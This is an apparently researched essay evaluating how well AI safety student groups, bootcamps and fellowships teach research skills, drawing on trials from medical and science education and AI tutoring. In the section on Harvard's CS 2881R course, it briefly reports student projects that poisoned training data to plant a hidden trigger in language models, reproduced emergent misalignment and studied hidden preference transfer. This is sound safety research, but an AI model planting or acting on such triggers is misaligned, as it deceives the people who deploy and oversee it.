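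The hindsight question also leaves the final rating unchecked. A participant who rates themselves a 7 on the last day may decide, after three months in a research job, that they should have said 4. Controlled experiments have also found that students' sense of how much they have learned can differ from their test results.

### ML Safety Scholars in 2022

An older programme was more like a student group, because most of its participants were undergraduates. In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran ML Safety Scholars online for ten weeks. Woodside, its project manager, reports that it admitted just over 100 of more than 450 applicants. Participants studied machine learning, deep learning and AI safety, and could do a project at the end. Teaching assistants held 16 office hours a week, and students received a $4,500 stipend.

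Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out, so about 61% finished. The most common reasons for leaving were personal, family or health problems (13 students) and wanting to use the time for other things (12). Eight found the content harder or more time-consuming than they expected. Applicants had confirmed that they could work 30 to 40 hours a week, but many told Woodside they had thought this was exaggerated. These results support the organisers who worried about how demanding bootcamps are for students. They also show that a stipend and regular help do not guarantee high retention in a remote course.

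Every graduate completed the anonymous survey, because they had to confirm doing so before receiving their final payment. Sixty-two per cent of them, about 39 people, rated the deep-learning part "very useful". Those 39 are about 38% of the 104 people who either graduated or dropped out. The share among everyone who started would be at least that high if dropouts' opinions were included, but nobody knows how much higher. Women were significantly more likely to drop out than men, so the survey under-represents women's experience.

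Woodside had exam and assignment results, which are better evidence than students' opinions. Students mostly did well on the final exam, and they had to pass programming assignments, usually with at least 70%. They also read research papers and wrote a summary of each with one non-trivial strength and one weakness. Students liked this exercise a great deal. One said it felt like "roleplaying as a researcher" and that papers now seemed approachable. Such confidence helps beginners, but someone still has to check whether the weaknesses they find are real.

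Among graduates, Woodside found no significant link between grades and having completed an introductory AI safety course, an online machine-learning course or advanced university mathematics. This is weak evidence against using such courses to select people for a technical programme, because the graduates' grades may have been too similar to reveal a difference. Students could resubmit failed work, and those who had done worst had often left.

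Woodside also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which makes the marks less reliable. Plagiarism was more common among struggling students, and Woodside thought the stipend had probably encouraged it. Today's coding agents would make such cheating harder to detect.

### A better test

A group could measure learning by giving members the same kind of research task before and after the programme and having someone else score it. A written critique is the easiest to organise. An experienced researcher chooses two unfamiliar papers and lists five serious weaknesses in each. Each time, members have 90 minutes to read one of the papers and write a page about it. They get one point for each weakness they find and another for proposing a check that would show how much it matters, up to 10 points. A valid objection not on the list can replace one that is.

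One paper will probably be easier than the other, so half the group should start with each. If everyone started with Paper A, and Paper B were two points easier, a real improvement of two points would show up as four.

| Members | First test | Last test | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the group | Paper A: 4 | Paper B: 8 | 4 |
| The other half | Paper B: 6 | Paper A: 6 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2 |

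The group would have measured an improvement of four points if everyone had started with Paper A, and none if everyone had started with Paper B. The marker should receive all the critiques together at the end, without names or dates.

An organiser could test members' replication skills by giving them three hours, a small model and a description of an experiment they have not seen, without the original code. Beginners may not finish, so the organiser should give marks for intermediate steps such as measuring the right quantity and including a control. Members should have the same AI tools both times and answer questions about their code afterwards. Nothing valuable should depend on the score, because members would then have a reason to cheat.

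ARENA already does something similar in its last week, when it encourages participants to choose a paper and replicate its results with teaching assistants on hand. For a fair test, ARENA would have to choose the paper, withhold help for the first few hours and set a comparable task at the start of the programme. ML Safety Scholars came close to the critique test, because students wrote paper summaries over several weeks and an independent marker could have scored the first and last ones.

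Small groups would still get imprecise answers. If individual gains typically vary by about two points around the average, a group of 12 could estimate its average gain to within about 1.3 points either way. Ten such groups using the same papers could estimate their combined average to within about 0.4. Marking all 240 critiques would take 60 hours at 15 minutes each. Kairos could pay for the marking and compare groups with and without an expert in the room. It should also pay dropouts to take the last test, since the average could otherwise rise just because the weakest members had left.

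## Records of research projects and later careers

Finished research is the most direct test of research-level understanding. Students have to choose an experiment, make it work and defend the conclusion, and an outsider can judge the result without relying on the students' own estimates of how much they learned. But most papers have several authors. A good paper is evidence that the team could do research, but one experienced member may have supplied most of the judgement, so it matters who else was on the team.

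### Projects with students as mentors

In 2025–26 the organisers of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative tried mentoring research themselves. They came up with project ideas and sorted graduates of the introductory courses into teams. They expected only two of the six projects to produce something publishable, and both took much longer than planned. Participants and organisers mainly blamed a lack of time. The organisers also thought they had failed to select the best people, because people can easily agree to a project and put in little effort later.

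Two publishable results from six teams would be respectable for people who had recently finished an introductory course. But with so few projects, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 4% to 78%. "Lack of time" is also hard to interpret, because a team that doesn't know what to try next may find it easier to say that everyone was busy.

The organisers also tried to encourage independent one- or two-week sprints, but this was less successful, since nobody pursued a project afterwards. They wonder whether this problem is worth solving, because anyone who wants to contribute to the field will eventually need initiative.

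The group's six projects with faculty mentors and student research managers had started a year earlier. Until then, according to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, only the most involved members had done research, and most of them were organisers. The organisers called the arrangement promising, but their later account gives no separate results for projects with faculty mentors, so outsiders cannot compare them with the others.

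The organisers have since worked more closely with faculty. They met about eight new professors in 2025–26, and these meetings led to several projects, including interpretability work on AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. More than six faculty members have verbally agreed to contribute to an AI safety research centre. This suggests that the organisers don't see student mentoring as a full substitute for faculty involvement.

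The University of Chicago's group also uses experienced organisers as research managers. One of its organisers, commenting on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, called this successful overall but gave no count of projects or papers. Projects typically still need an outside mentor, but don't take much of the mentor's time. The organiser thought the main benefit was a first research experience for beginners who would probably not get into SPAR. They estimated that this makes a student ready for a job in AI safety about a year sooner, although the whole path still takes at least three years.

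Georgia Tech's organisers replied that more than 95% of the new undergraduates who come to them for research have already had some exposure to technical research. If so, many presumably got it in a professor's laboratory, so a project with only student mentors can still depend on earlier faculty guidance.

### The Research Fellows at Harvard and MIT

In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups paired 20 undergraduate and graduate students with research mentors. According to Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, the programme started only in late October, and most students did little research that term. In the comments, an organiser guessed that there were six to ten projects with one to three students each, and that almost none of the students had done research before.

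The organiser thought most of the value came from learning, and had told students that some of the projects were unlikely to help with alignment. In a few cases, the mentor effectively took on an assistant for a project they already worked on full-time. The organiser thought an hour a week from a mentor was plenty, which fits Chicago's experience that a little outside help can be enough.

The same organiser advised groups without such mentors to teach machine learning instead. Georgia Tech's later experience supports only part of that advice. Its self-mentored projects struggled, but so did the coding groups it has since closed.

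### Papers by group members

According to *Technical Papers* by Harvard's AISST, Kevin Wang, a member of the group, is an author of *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the well-known Redwood study of "Mary" and "John". All five authors are affiliated with Redwood Research, and one of them, Jacob Steinhardt, is also at Berkeley. The paper doesn't specify who supervised whom, and it thanks 11 other people for feedback. Because Wang worked with professional researchers, the paper is not evidence that students can manage without experts.

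It is still a good example of what research-level judgement involves. To test whether the attention heads they had identified explained the model's behaviour, the researchers disabled all the others. The remaining heads reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, but a simpler set of heads did about as well, which makes the result less convincing.

They therefore tried a harder test. If an explanation is complete, disabling some of its heads should have the same effect whether or not the rest of the model is running. Their explanation passed this test with randomly chosen heads, while the simpler one failed. They then searched for the sets of heads that would make their own explanation look worst, and reported finding some for which it was wrong by almost as much as the model's whole original preference.

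Students who stopped after the first test would have had an impressive percentage but no way to tell a good explanation from a poor one. The paper does not show which of its five authors insisted on going further.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses interpretability to prove guarantees about how well a model performs. Its acknowledgements credit the mentoring programme of the Cambridge student group CAISH with setting up the collaboration between some of the authors and paying for computing and in-person research sprints. But the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, funded the project, and the researcher Paul Christiano advised the team throughout.

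The Georgia Tech group's work comes closest to research by students alone. In April 2025 one of its organisers posted a Georgia Tech news item announcing three papers by members. Yixiong Hao led the work on *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025). The team found that this method of steering models works on text similar to the examples used to build it but has clear limits elsewhere, and that it does less damage to larger models.

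The team used the university's computing cluster and thanked six people for feedback on "numerous drafts". Two of them, Kartik Goyal and Animesh Garg, are professors at Georgia Tech. Commenting on drafts is much less than supervision, but a team can learn from the comments what is wrong with its evidence. One of the other two papers was a collaboration with researchers at Google DeepMind. Three group members wrote the other, which is about image-generating models.

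All three papers were for workshops at large conferences, which usually accept papers more readily than the main programme. A year later, a Georgia Tech article credited the group with 13 papers at top conferences over two years. If these three are among them, the total includes workshop papers. The article also describes a first-year student, Ishan Khire, who joined the group and began research on protein structure with a member of the computing faculty through the group's connections.

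The Harvard group's total needs even more careful interpretation. AISST (2024) reported more than 24 technical and governance works by members since June 2024. The article describes 25, so the total must include three papers by a postdoctoral researcher on interpreting MRI scans, which have little to do with AI safety. Eleven of the 25 name a current Harvard undergraduate or a 2024 graduate as a contributor. Rowan Wang, then early in college, contributed to two of these eleven, both on protecting language models against attack.

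Outside collaborators are also common in these 11. One undergraduate wrote with a Harvard professor of government, another worked with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, and a third was an intern at METR. Cole Salvador was the sole author of a policy report on licensing large AI projects, though a sole author can still have a supervisor. The list is strong evidence that undergraduates can contribute to research within a few years of starting college, but it contains no clear case of students producing a technical paper without experienced researchers.

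### A course taught by a professor

Harvard's CS 2881R, a course taught by faculty, is roughly comparable to the student-run groups. Boaz Barak, a professor who also works at OpenAI, taught it in autumn 2025 with four teaching fellows. According to *CS 2881R* (2025), students needed a solid background in proofs, probability and basic machine learning, and attendance was mandatory. Guest lecturers included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Barak encouraged students to use AI tools as much as they could, and expected more ambitious projects in return.

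Chooi, Siwek and Wang, who took the course, report that before the first lecture every student reproduced a paper on emergent misalignment, which is when narrow training makes a model behave badly in other areas too. Each week, a student or group presented a new experiment to the class.

The first presenter, Valerio Pepe, asked whether the effect also works in reverse. Pepe trained a small language model on 6,000 answers about bioethics that followed good ethical principles. Its alignment score on questions about environmental policy, an unrelated subject, rose from 77.6 to 82.4, which suggests that the good behaviour spread beyond bioethics.

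In another experiment, Pepe trained a small model on its own answers to ordinary questions without particular ethical content. Its alignment score rose from 76.6 to 87.9, a larger gain than in the first experiment. The bioethics answers in the first experiment were also the model's own, so that gain may be due more to training on its own answers than to their ethical content. The two experiments used different questions and AI judges, so the sizes of the gains are not strictly comparable, but the second is still a useful check on the first.

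Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists 19 projects. In one, students trained 175 copies of a language model with different amounts of poisoned data to find out how much it takes to plant a hidden trigger. The trigger worked half the time when about 3.6% of the data was poisoned. Near that threshold, identical data produced the trigger in some runs and not in others. A team that trained each version only once would have missed this variation.

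Another team used a small open model to reproduce an Anthropic result in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model to name it. The students' model succeeded 20% of the time, but the result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The model was much better at judging how strongly the students had inserted the concept, with up to 70% accuracy.

The course's nineteen finished projects in one semester are hard to compare with Georgia Tech's two publishable projects out of six, because a list of final projects leaves out any that students abandoned, and a project can earn a good grade without being publishable. The course also gave students a deadline, credit and a reason to set aside time. Georgia Tech's teams mainly complained about time, so those conditions could explain much of the difference. A student group might be able to get them by arranging independent-study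 credit with a professor, even one who knows little about AI safety.

Jay Chooi helps run AISST, one of the best-resourced student groups, but still took Barak's course, partly to learn about threats that Chooi might have overlooked. For the final project, Chooi and three others examined how a model can pick up another model's hidden preferences from lists of numbers. The project can't show how much Chooi learned from Barak and how much from AISST.

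### Where members went next

Career records cover more people than papers do, but they measure understanding less directly. The Georgia Tech group's 15 or more placements in 2025–26 include MATS, METR and Anthropic's fellowship. They also include the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and work at either is unlikely to involve reproducing experiments. One organiser became chief of staff at METR, which is an important job but not mainly a research one.

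The group admitted about 169 people to its introductory courses that year. If the fifteen people who found positions had all been among them, they would make up about 9% of those admitted, but some had probably joined earlier. The organisers report that almost every member who had completed a competitive fellowship had been interested in AI safety from early on. They advise other groups to find such people and spend most of their time on them. This is sensible advice for a club, but it makes placements a poor measure of teaching.

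The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which helps students found new groups, makes a larger claim about student groups in general. It cites a 2023 survey in which university groups were the most common influence on the careers of people working on catastrophic risks. Asya, a member of the grantmaking team that ran the survey, reports in the post *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 82 of 329 respondents (25%) listed a university group among the four most important influences on their career. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came next with 20%.

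The claim is accurate, but three-quarters of respondents did not list a university group. The category also covered groups outside AI safety, and Asya's examples include people who came through effective altruism clubs, which encourage students to use their careers to do as much good as possible. The team that ran the survey worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the groups. Respondents included both people already in the field and promising people who were only likely to enter it.

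A reading group can influence someone's career without teaching them research. Adam, one of Asya's examples, joined a Harvard reading group and made most of his close friends there. He met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a retreat, then did MATS at Redwood and stayed. The group may have been decisive for Adam's career, but most of his research training came later from professionals.

Holton and Yagudin tried to separate people whose careers a programme had changed from those who were already heading into the field. They studied AI Safety Camp, where teams work on a research project with a mentor, and followed 101 participants from three online camps. Twenty-one had no publication on AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project itself or follow-up work on it. Excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight,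 or 7.9% of all participants followed. Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

In a survey of participants, four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The share would fall to 4 of 249 (1.6%) if nobody who ignored the survey had changed direction. The camp's organisers commissioned the study from Arb Research, whose two directors were alumni of the camp, though the main investigator worked independently.

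The estimate is more careful than a list of successful alumni, but it has no comparison group. Some of the eight might have published without the camp, and some of the 13 whom the researchers removed might not have. The researchers also did not assess the quality of the publications, and publication alone is weak evidence of quality. A student reading group would probably have a lower rate, because the camp supplies a research mentor.

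### How selection can look like teaching

Suppose 100 students apply to a bootcamp that admits the strongest 20. Without it, 10 of those 20 would find a research position within two years. In the next four groups of 20, ranked by strength, the numbers would be five, three, one and one. The table shows what happens if the bootcamp teaches nothing, and if it raises each participant's chance of finding a position by 10 percentage points.

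| | Admitted (20) | Rejected (80) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching effect | 10 placed, 50% | 10 placed, 12.5% | 37.5 points |
| Teaching adds 10 points | 12 placed, 60% | 10 placed, 12.5% | 47.5 points |

If a bootcamp selected applicants who were already four times as likely to find a position as those it rejected, its alumni would show the same difference even if the program had no effect. A bootcamp that did help could accurately report that 12 of its 20 participants found positions, even though 10 of those 12 would have found one without it.

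The organisers could estimate the real effect by identifying the strongest 40 applicants and drawing lots for the 20 places. Without the bootcamp, 15 of the 40 would find positions, so on average the rate would be 37.5% among those who lost the draw and 47.5% among those who won it. But chance could easily hide a difference of 10 points between two groups of 20. To detect it reliably, the organisers would need nearly 400 people in each group, far more than any bootcamp of this kind admits in a year.

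The example assumes that organisers can recognise the strongest applicants, which is difficult. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that an effective altruism group at Yale found no link between its admission scores and how engaged participants later became. It notes that this finding is limited, because in some terms the group admitted only about 15 of the nearly 40 people it had interviewed, and a score can't predict much among people who all scored highly.

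MATS, which works on a larger scale, has also found it hard to predict from applications how well fellows will do. In May 2026 it analysed its admissions across five cohorts (MATS, 2026). For three of them, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. MATS concluded that it could at best hope to identify applicants who were unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth precisely was largely guesswork.

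Selection effects could still be large, because mentors rated only the people who got in, not the much weaker applicants whom MATS had rejected. But the findings suggest that applicants just above and just below the cut-off are often very similar. Organisers could learn more by comparing those two groups than by comparing all their alumni with everyone they turned away.

A rough comparison of this type is possible at Georgia Tech, where the technical introductory course accepted 58 of 150 applicants in autumn 2025 and 68 of 88 the following spring. If placements mostly reflect selection, the more selective autumn cohort should do clearly better. But the applicant pools also differed, with 29 non-students in autumn and 3 in spring.

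### Whether ARENA and ARBOx mainly signal ability

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argued that ARENA benefited the field mainly by signalling to other programmes that its participants were capable. Many participants had done AI safety research before they arrived. At least four alumni of ARBOx, the two-week version, had gone on to elite fellowships, but the author suspected that all four would have had a good chance of getting in without it. If two weeks were enough to give people a large boost, it was unclear what ARENA's extra three weeks added.

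James, an ARENA organiser, replied that the success of ARBOx alumni could just as easily mean that a structured course makes people better applicants. He also pointed to the skill ratings ARENA collects before and after each round. Lester believes that much of ARBOx's value lies in confidence and motivation. If so, two weeks could provide most of that value, which would explain the shorter course's strong record. Lester looked informally at the survey data, where participants with more research experience found ARBOx no less useful for their technical skills.

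The author then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word. The argument about the four alumni was about selection. If they would have won the fellowships anyway, ARBOx made no difference. Signalling would mean that acceptance to ARBOx, rather than anything learned there, got someone a fellowship they would otherwise have missed.

ARENA has some evidence that selection alone does not explain its graduates' later success. James said the organisers had looked at what happened to applicants near the cut-off and found that attending had an effect. They have not published the analysis, and James acknowledged that signalling could explain the effect. If an ARENA graduate gets into MATS and an equally strong applicant whom ARENA rejected does not, the graduate may have better skills or just a better CV.

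Data from MATS offer limited evidence against signalling. Its summer 2026 application form asked about 2,200 applicants which types of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares the number of types with whether a mentor ranked the applicant for a place. A randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher number than a randomly chosen unranked one about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Having more types of experience therefore hardly helps, but having attended a well-known course or programme might. MATS can't easily check this, because a fault in the form mixed up the questions about which courses and programmes applicants had attended.

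MATS alumni credit skill and reputation about equally. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents attributed the program's effect on them to greater research or technical skill, 30 to a stronger CV, 24 to professional connections and 21 to a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. MATS also provides months of mentored research, so its alumni may credit skill more than ARENA's would.

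One former ARENA participant, commenting on the proposal, doubted that the exercises had made them a much better researcher. They valued the confidence to pursue research, the validation of getting in, the friends they made and the time among researchers in London. They still thought most people interested in AI safety would do better to attend than not.

This matters for student groups that borrow ARENA's exercises. A group with an open coding track gives its members the notebooks and perhaps some friends, but little prestige, because anyone can join. If the former participant is right, such a group is copying the part of ARENA that contributes least to research ability.

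## Controlled studies of learning with and without expert guidance

In a controlled study of learning, researchers teach similar groups in different ways and then give everyone the same test. If they assign people to groups at random, talent and motivation should be about equal in each, so a large difference in scores probably comes from the teaching.

Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of expert guidance in a student AI safety programme. The closest work is *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which covers a student group at a top university, ML Safety Scholars, undergraduate research stipends and the Atlas Fellowship, a rationality programme with some AI safety content. Its estimates, in "quality-adjusted research years", come from a model and depend on the modellers' assumptions about participants. One reader who looked through the code found every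 ability setting equal to one, and asked where a tenfold figure had come from.

The useful trials are in other subjects, mainly medicine, biology, physics and programming. Many researchers report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average student ahead of 58% of the comparison group, and a gain of 0.5 would move them ahead of 69%.

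### Journal clubs in medicine

Doctors have met in journal clubs to discuss papers for well over a century. The format is close to that of a student paper-reading group, but the randomised evidence for it is weak. *The use of journal clubs to teach evidence-based medicine to health professionals* (Ilic, de Voogt and Oldroyd, 2020) combined five randomised trials with 378 participants. Journal club members scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on knowledge than people who learned in other ways (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.39), so the true benefit could be zero or moderate. The comparison groups were also taught, so even a benefit of zero wouldn't mean that journal clubs teach nothing.

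A 2011 systematic review included studies with weaker designs, and its results look better. Scores on tests of critical appraisal (judging whether a study's evidence supports its conclusions) improved in five of the seven studies that measured them. Participants' confidence in their critical appraisal improved in all seven studies that measured it. Of the 18 studies in the review, 16 relied at least partly on self-reports, and only four used validated tests.

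Critical appraisal matters most here because student groups can't easily check how well they do it. *Model for implementation of a modern journal club* describes a randomised trial by Linzer in which junior doctors with access to a journal club reported better reading habits and gained clinical knowledge, but did not get better at critical appraisal.

Other kinds of teaching seem to do more for critical appraisal. According to *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?*, four systematic reviews found that teaching critical appraisal improved people's knowledge of it. The benefits may not last, though. In one study of a related skill, asking answerable questions, the improvement had disappeared after a year.

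In *Simulated Randomized Controlled Trial to Learn Critical Appraisal (SiRCA)*, Basheer, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 118 medical students in India to two versions of a course. One group had lectures and a journal club. The other had a journal club and took part in a mock trial of a "brainy pill" that was supposed to help people solve puzzles. These students watched a computer randomise them, ate identical toffees from two jars and handed in their puzzle answers. The teachers used each step to explain an idea, such as why the toffees had to look the same.

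On a test immediately afterwards, the mock-trial group averaged 68.1 points and the other group 50.2, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. The marker did not know who was in which group. The effect is very large for an educational experiment and would probably shrink over time. The mock trial also covered exactly the ideas on the test. Still, both groups discussed papers, so discussion alone can't explain the difference.

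A student AI safety group could copy the idea with few resources. One member plants a behaviour in one of two small models, and the others use a method from a paper to work out which model was altered. If they test only the altered model, they may well mistake something common to both models for the planted behaviour. After that, they are more likely to notice when a paper has no control.

The medical studies probably make AI safety reading groups look more effective than they are, because doctors mostly judge clinical trials, for which they have standard checklists covering randomisation, blinding and dropouts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have no equally settled list of what counts as good evidence. The 2011 reviewers thought that mentoring, a little training in research methods and structured appraisal tools were among the things that might make a club effective. Students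 can organise the training and write a checklist, but they would still want an expert to read the checklist.

### The CREATE method

Biology teachers have a more structured way of reading papers, called CREATE. Hoskins, Stevens and Nehm introduced it at the City College of New York in *Selective Use of the Primary Literature Transforms the Classroom Into a Virtual Laboratory* (2007). According to *Teach different*, the name stands for Consider, Read, Elucidate the hypothesis, Analyse and interpret the data, and Think of the next Experiment. A group might apply it to Redwood's study of "Mary" and "John".

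| Step | What students do | With the Redwood study |
|---|---|---|
| Consider | Map the main ideas in the introduction and how they connect | Link "attention head", "name" and "prediction" with verbs |
| Read | Work through the methods and sketch the experiment | Draw which activity the researchers altered, and where |
| Elucidate | State the hypothesis behind each figure | "If these heads copy the name, the model should do worse without them" |
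| Analyse | Interpret the results before reading the researchers' own interpretation | Notice that other heads partly take over |
| Think | Propose a follow-up experiment and defend it | Test whether a larger model uses similar heads |

*Teaching the process of science with primary literature* describes a method in which teachers give students a paper in sections, first removing the title, authors and abstract so that students have to interpret the evidence without knowing the paper's conclusion. In a course described in *Using primary literature on SARS‐CoV‐2 to promote student learning about evolution*, students read four papers this way, with a different section and assignment for each class.

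Hoskins and colleagues used a series of papers from the same laboratory, so after students had proposed their own next experiments, they could read the next paper and see what the scientists had done. This is useful for a group without an expert because it provides at least one good answer to compare with. A student's proposal may differ from the published one and still be sound. But if the researchers added a control that nobody in the group had thought of, the members have learned something they could not easily have discovered through discussion.

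The evidence that CREATE works better than other methods is thin. In the original study, Hoskins and colleagues found that students' critical thinking improved during the course, but they had no comparison class. Stevens and Hoskins later reported gains at other colleges where newly trained faculty taught the method. But Segura-Totten and Dalman (2013) compared CREATE with a more traditional way of analysing papers and found that CREATE produced no greater gains in critical thinking. Careful reading with a teacher may help whether or not it follows CREATE's five steps.

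All of these courses also had a teacher. *Annotated primary scientific literature* describes CREATE as a method in which faculty redesign their courses. Students can use the table above by themselves, but someone has to choose a good series of papers and notice when everyone has misread a figure.

### Why beginners need guidance

Educational psychologists have long disagreed about how much guidance learners need. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued that beginners learn badly when they have to discover things for themselves.

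Their argument starts with working memory, which holds information while people think about it and has room for only a few unfamiliar items at a time. Someone searching for a solution has to keep track of the goal, their current position and what they have already tried, which leaves little room for learning why a solution works. A worked example removes the need to search, leaving more room for that learning.

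A student who gets an error in their first attention layer has to think about the dimensions of several arrays, PyTorch's syntax and what the layer is for. They may keep swapping dimensions until the error disappears, and remember only that swapping helped. A student who has studied a correct layer line by line has a better chance of understanding the mistake.

Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn replied in 2007 that the critics had grouped very different methods together. In good problem-based courses, teachers ask questions, break up difficult tasks and explain things when students need it, so these courses are not minimally guided. Kuhn questioned the aim of the comparison, arguing that direct teaching may be an efficient way to pass on established knowledge, but students also need to learn how to investigate a question. Neither reply gives much support to a group that hands beginners an open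 problem and leaves them to work on it without guidance.

In 2016, Lazonder and Harmsen combined 72 studies of inquiry learning, in which students investigate a question much as a scientist would. Students with more guidance scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on tests of what they had learned, and their work during the task was 0.71 standard deviations better. The type of guidance did not clearly affect test scores.

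Much of the guidance in these studies consisted of prompts, hints or explanations, which a worksheet or computer program can provide. By that standard, someone working through ARENA's notebooks without a professor still has plenty of guidance, because the notebooks include explanations, hints, tests and a task that an expert has divided into manageable steps. They lose nearly all of this guidance when they start an independent project, which may be one reason groups find projects so much harder to run than exercises.

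Learners need less help as they gain knowledge. An experienced programmer recognises a familiar pattern as a single item, so it takes up little working memory. An explanation of something they already understand only distracts them. Teaching that helps beginners can therefore become useless or even harmful for more advanced learners, which Kalyuga and colleagues named the expertise reversal effect in 2003.

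But this applies subject by subject. *Perceptions of scientific research literature and strategies for reading papers* suggests that even experienced researchers read more superficially outside their own field, because they lack the background knowledge to understand the details. A student who has finished the interpretability exercises may need little help with attention heads but a lot with debate experiments. So it would be a mistake to withdraw guidance from a whole group because its members have all passed an introductory course.

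Guidance also has to be specific enough to act on. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different types of AI feedback. Direct suggestions nearly tripled the odds of students revising their work, compared with questions that only asked them to reflect. For the same reason, a facilitator who asks "What's wrong with this paper?" may get silence, while a more specific question, such as "What would this number be for a random direction?", gives people somewhere to start.

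### Students as teachers

Universities have used students as teachers for decades. In peer-led team learning, which began in chemistry courses, groups of roughly six to eight students solve problems every week with a leader who recently did well in the same course. Wilson and Varma-Nelson reviewed the research in 2016 and found that most studies reported better results for students in these groups.

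Some of that benefit may come from students spending more time on the subject. Chan and Bauer (2015) randomly assigned general chemistry students to either peer-led groups or other study activities that took the same amount of time, and found no significant difference in exam scores. Peer-led groups may still be worth running if they lead people to do work they would otherwise skip, which is also how coding tracks seem to help.

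Professors usually choose the problems and train the student leaders, so the results don't apply directly to a club without faculty. The leaders also teach material that has known answers and that they have already learned in a course. But a student leading a discussion of last month's interpretability paper may be reading it for the first time.

A recent trial at Stanford is closer to what a well-run student group could do. Duchi, Hartog and Sun (*What's Old Is New*, 2026) randomly assigned students in an introductory probability course to either weekly tutorials or ordinary graded homework with optional problem sessions. In each 50-minute tutorial, four students met with a teaching assistant or the professor, and each student had to solve a problem at the board without notes.

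The problems were new versions of that week's homework. After calculating the chance of a flush in Texas Hold'em, for instance, a student might have to find the chance that two bridge partners hold at least ten cards of one suit between them. This required understanding the homework well enough to adapt its method, so a student who had copied the answer from a language model would probably get stuck. Students did not know which problem they would get. Tutors graded effort and participation, not correctness, and the other students could help.

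Tutorial students scored 14.9 percentage points higher on the midterm and 11.4 points higher on the final exam. Duchi and colleagues report a one-sided 95% lower bound of 5.3 points for the gain on the final. The analysis covers 66 of the 80 students who enrolled, with two missing from the final. The main complication is that students in the control group could skip their weekly sessions, so part of the gain may come from extra time with a teacher.

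The university has also hired senior undergraduates to lead tutorials, apparently with success, although the trial did not compare them with professors. The teaching team gave tutors a plan for every problem, including follow-up questions. A student group could divide the work similarly, with an outside researcher spending an hour writing four variations on a paper's main calculation and student facilitators using them with as many small groups as they liked.

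### AI as a substitute tutor

Students without an expert can ask a language model at any hour. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran the most discouraging large trial of this, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, and published it in October 2026 as *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add the university's AI assistant to their classes, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026).

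When sections of the same course were compared, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, the gap was 0.29 standard deviations and less certain. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

The assistant seems unlikely to have caused the whole loss of 0.37 standard deviations, because only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it. If it harmed only them, they would have had to lose an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported, partly because so few students used the assistant. About 40% of those who did had only one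 session.

The assistant might have changed what instructors did, or the two groups of instructors might have differed by chance. The university's provost told Palmer that the study had produced no clear findings (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026).

Most students weren't using the assistant as a tutor. Nearly three-quarters of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The assistant had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of the term. So the trial gives little reason to avoid AI tutoring, though it suggests that offering students a chatbot won't achieve much.

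Trials with more structured use have generally gone better. In one that Fan describes, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students different versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Students with the ordinary version did 48% better than a control group during practice, but 17% worse on an exam without it. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better during practice and about as well as the control group on the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but students did not learn more than the control group.

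A much larger trial, with about 7,200 students, did find a benefit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly chose which classes would get them immediately and which a term later. Many of the tools were coaches that asked questions, or tutors for exam practice. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

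Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to the instructors' knowledge of their students and courses. If they are right, the AI was partly a way to deliver faculty guidance more often. The same may be true of an earlier Harvard study, in which 194 physics students did better with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class with a human instructor. According to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the teaching team wrote instructions for every lesson.

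AI tutors can also work without a professor's preparation. In *StudentBench* (2026), students learning material for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, were randomly assigned an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors worked from two general prompts and chose what to teach. Students gained about as much from them as from human tutors.

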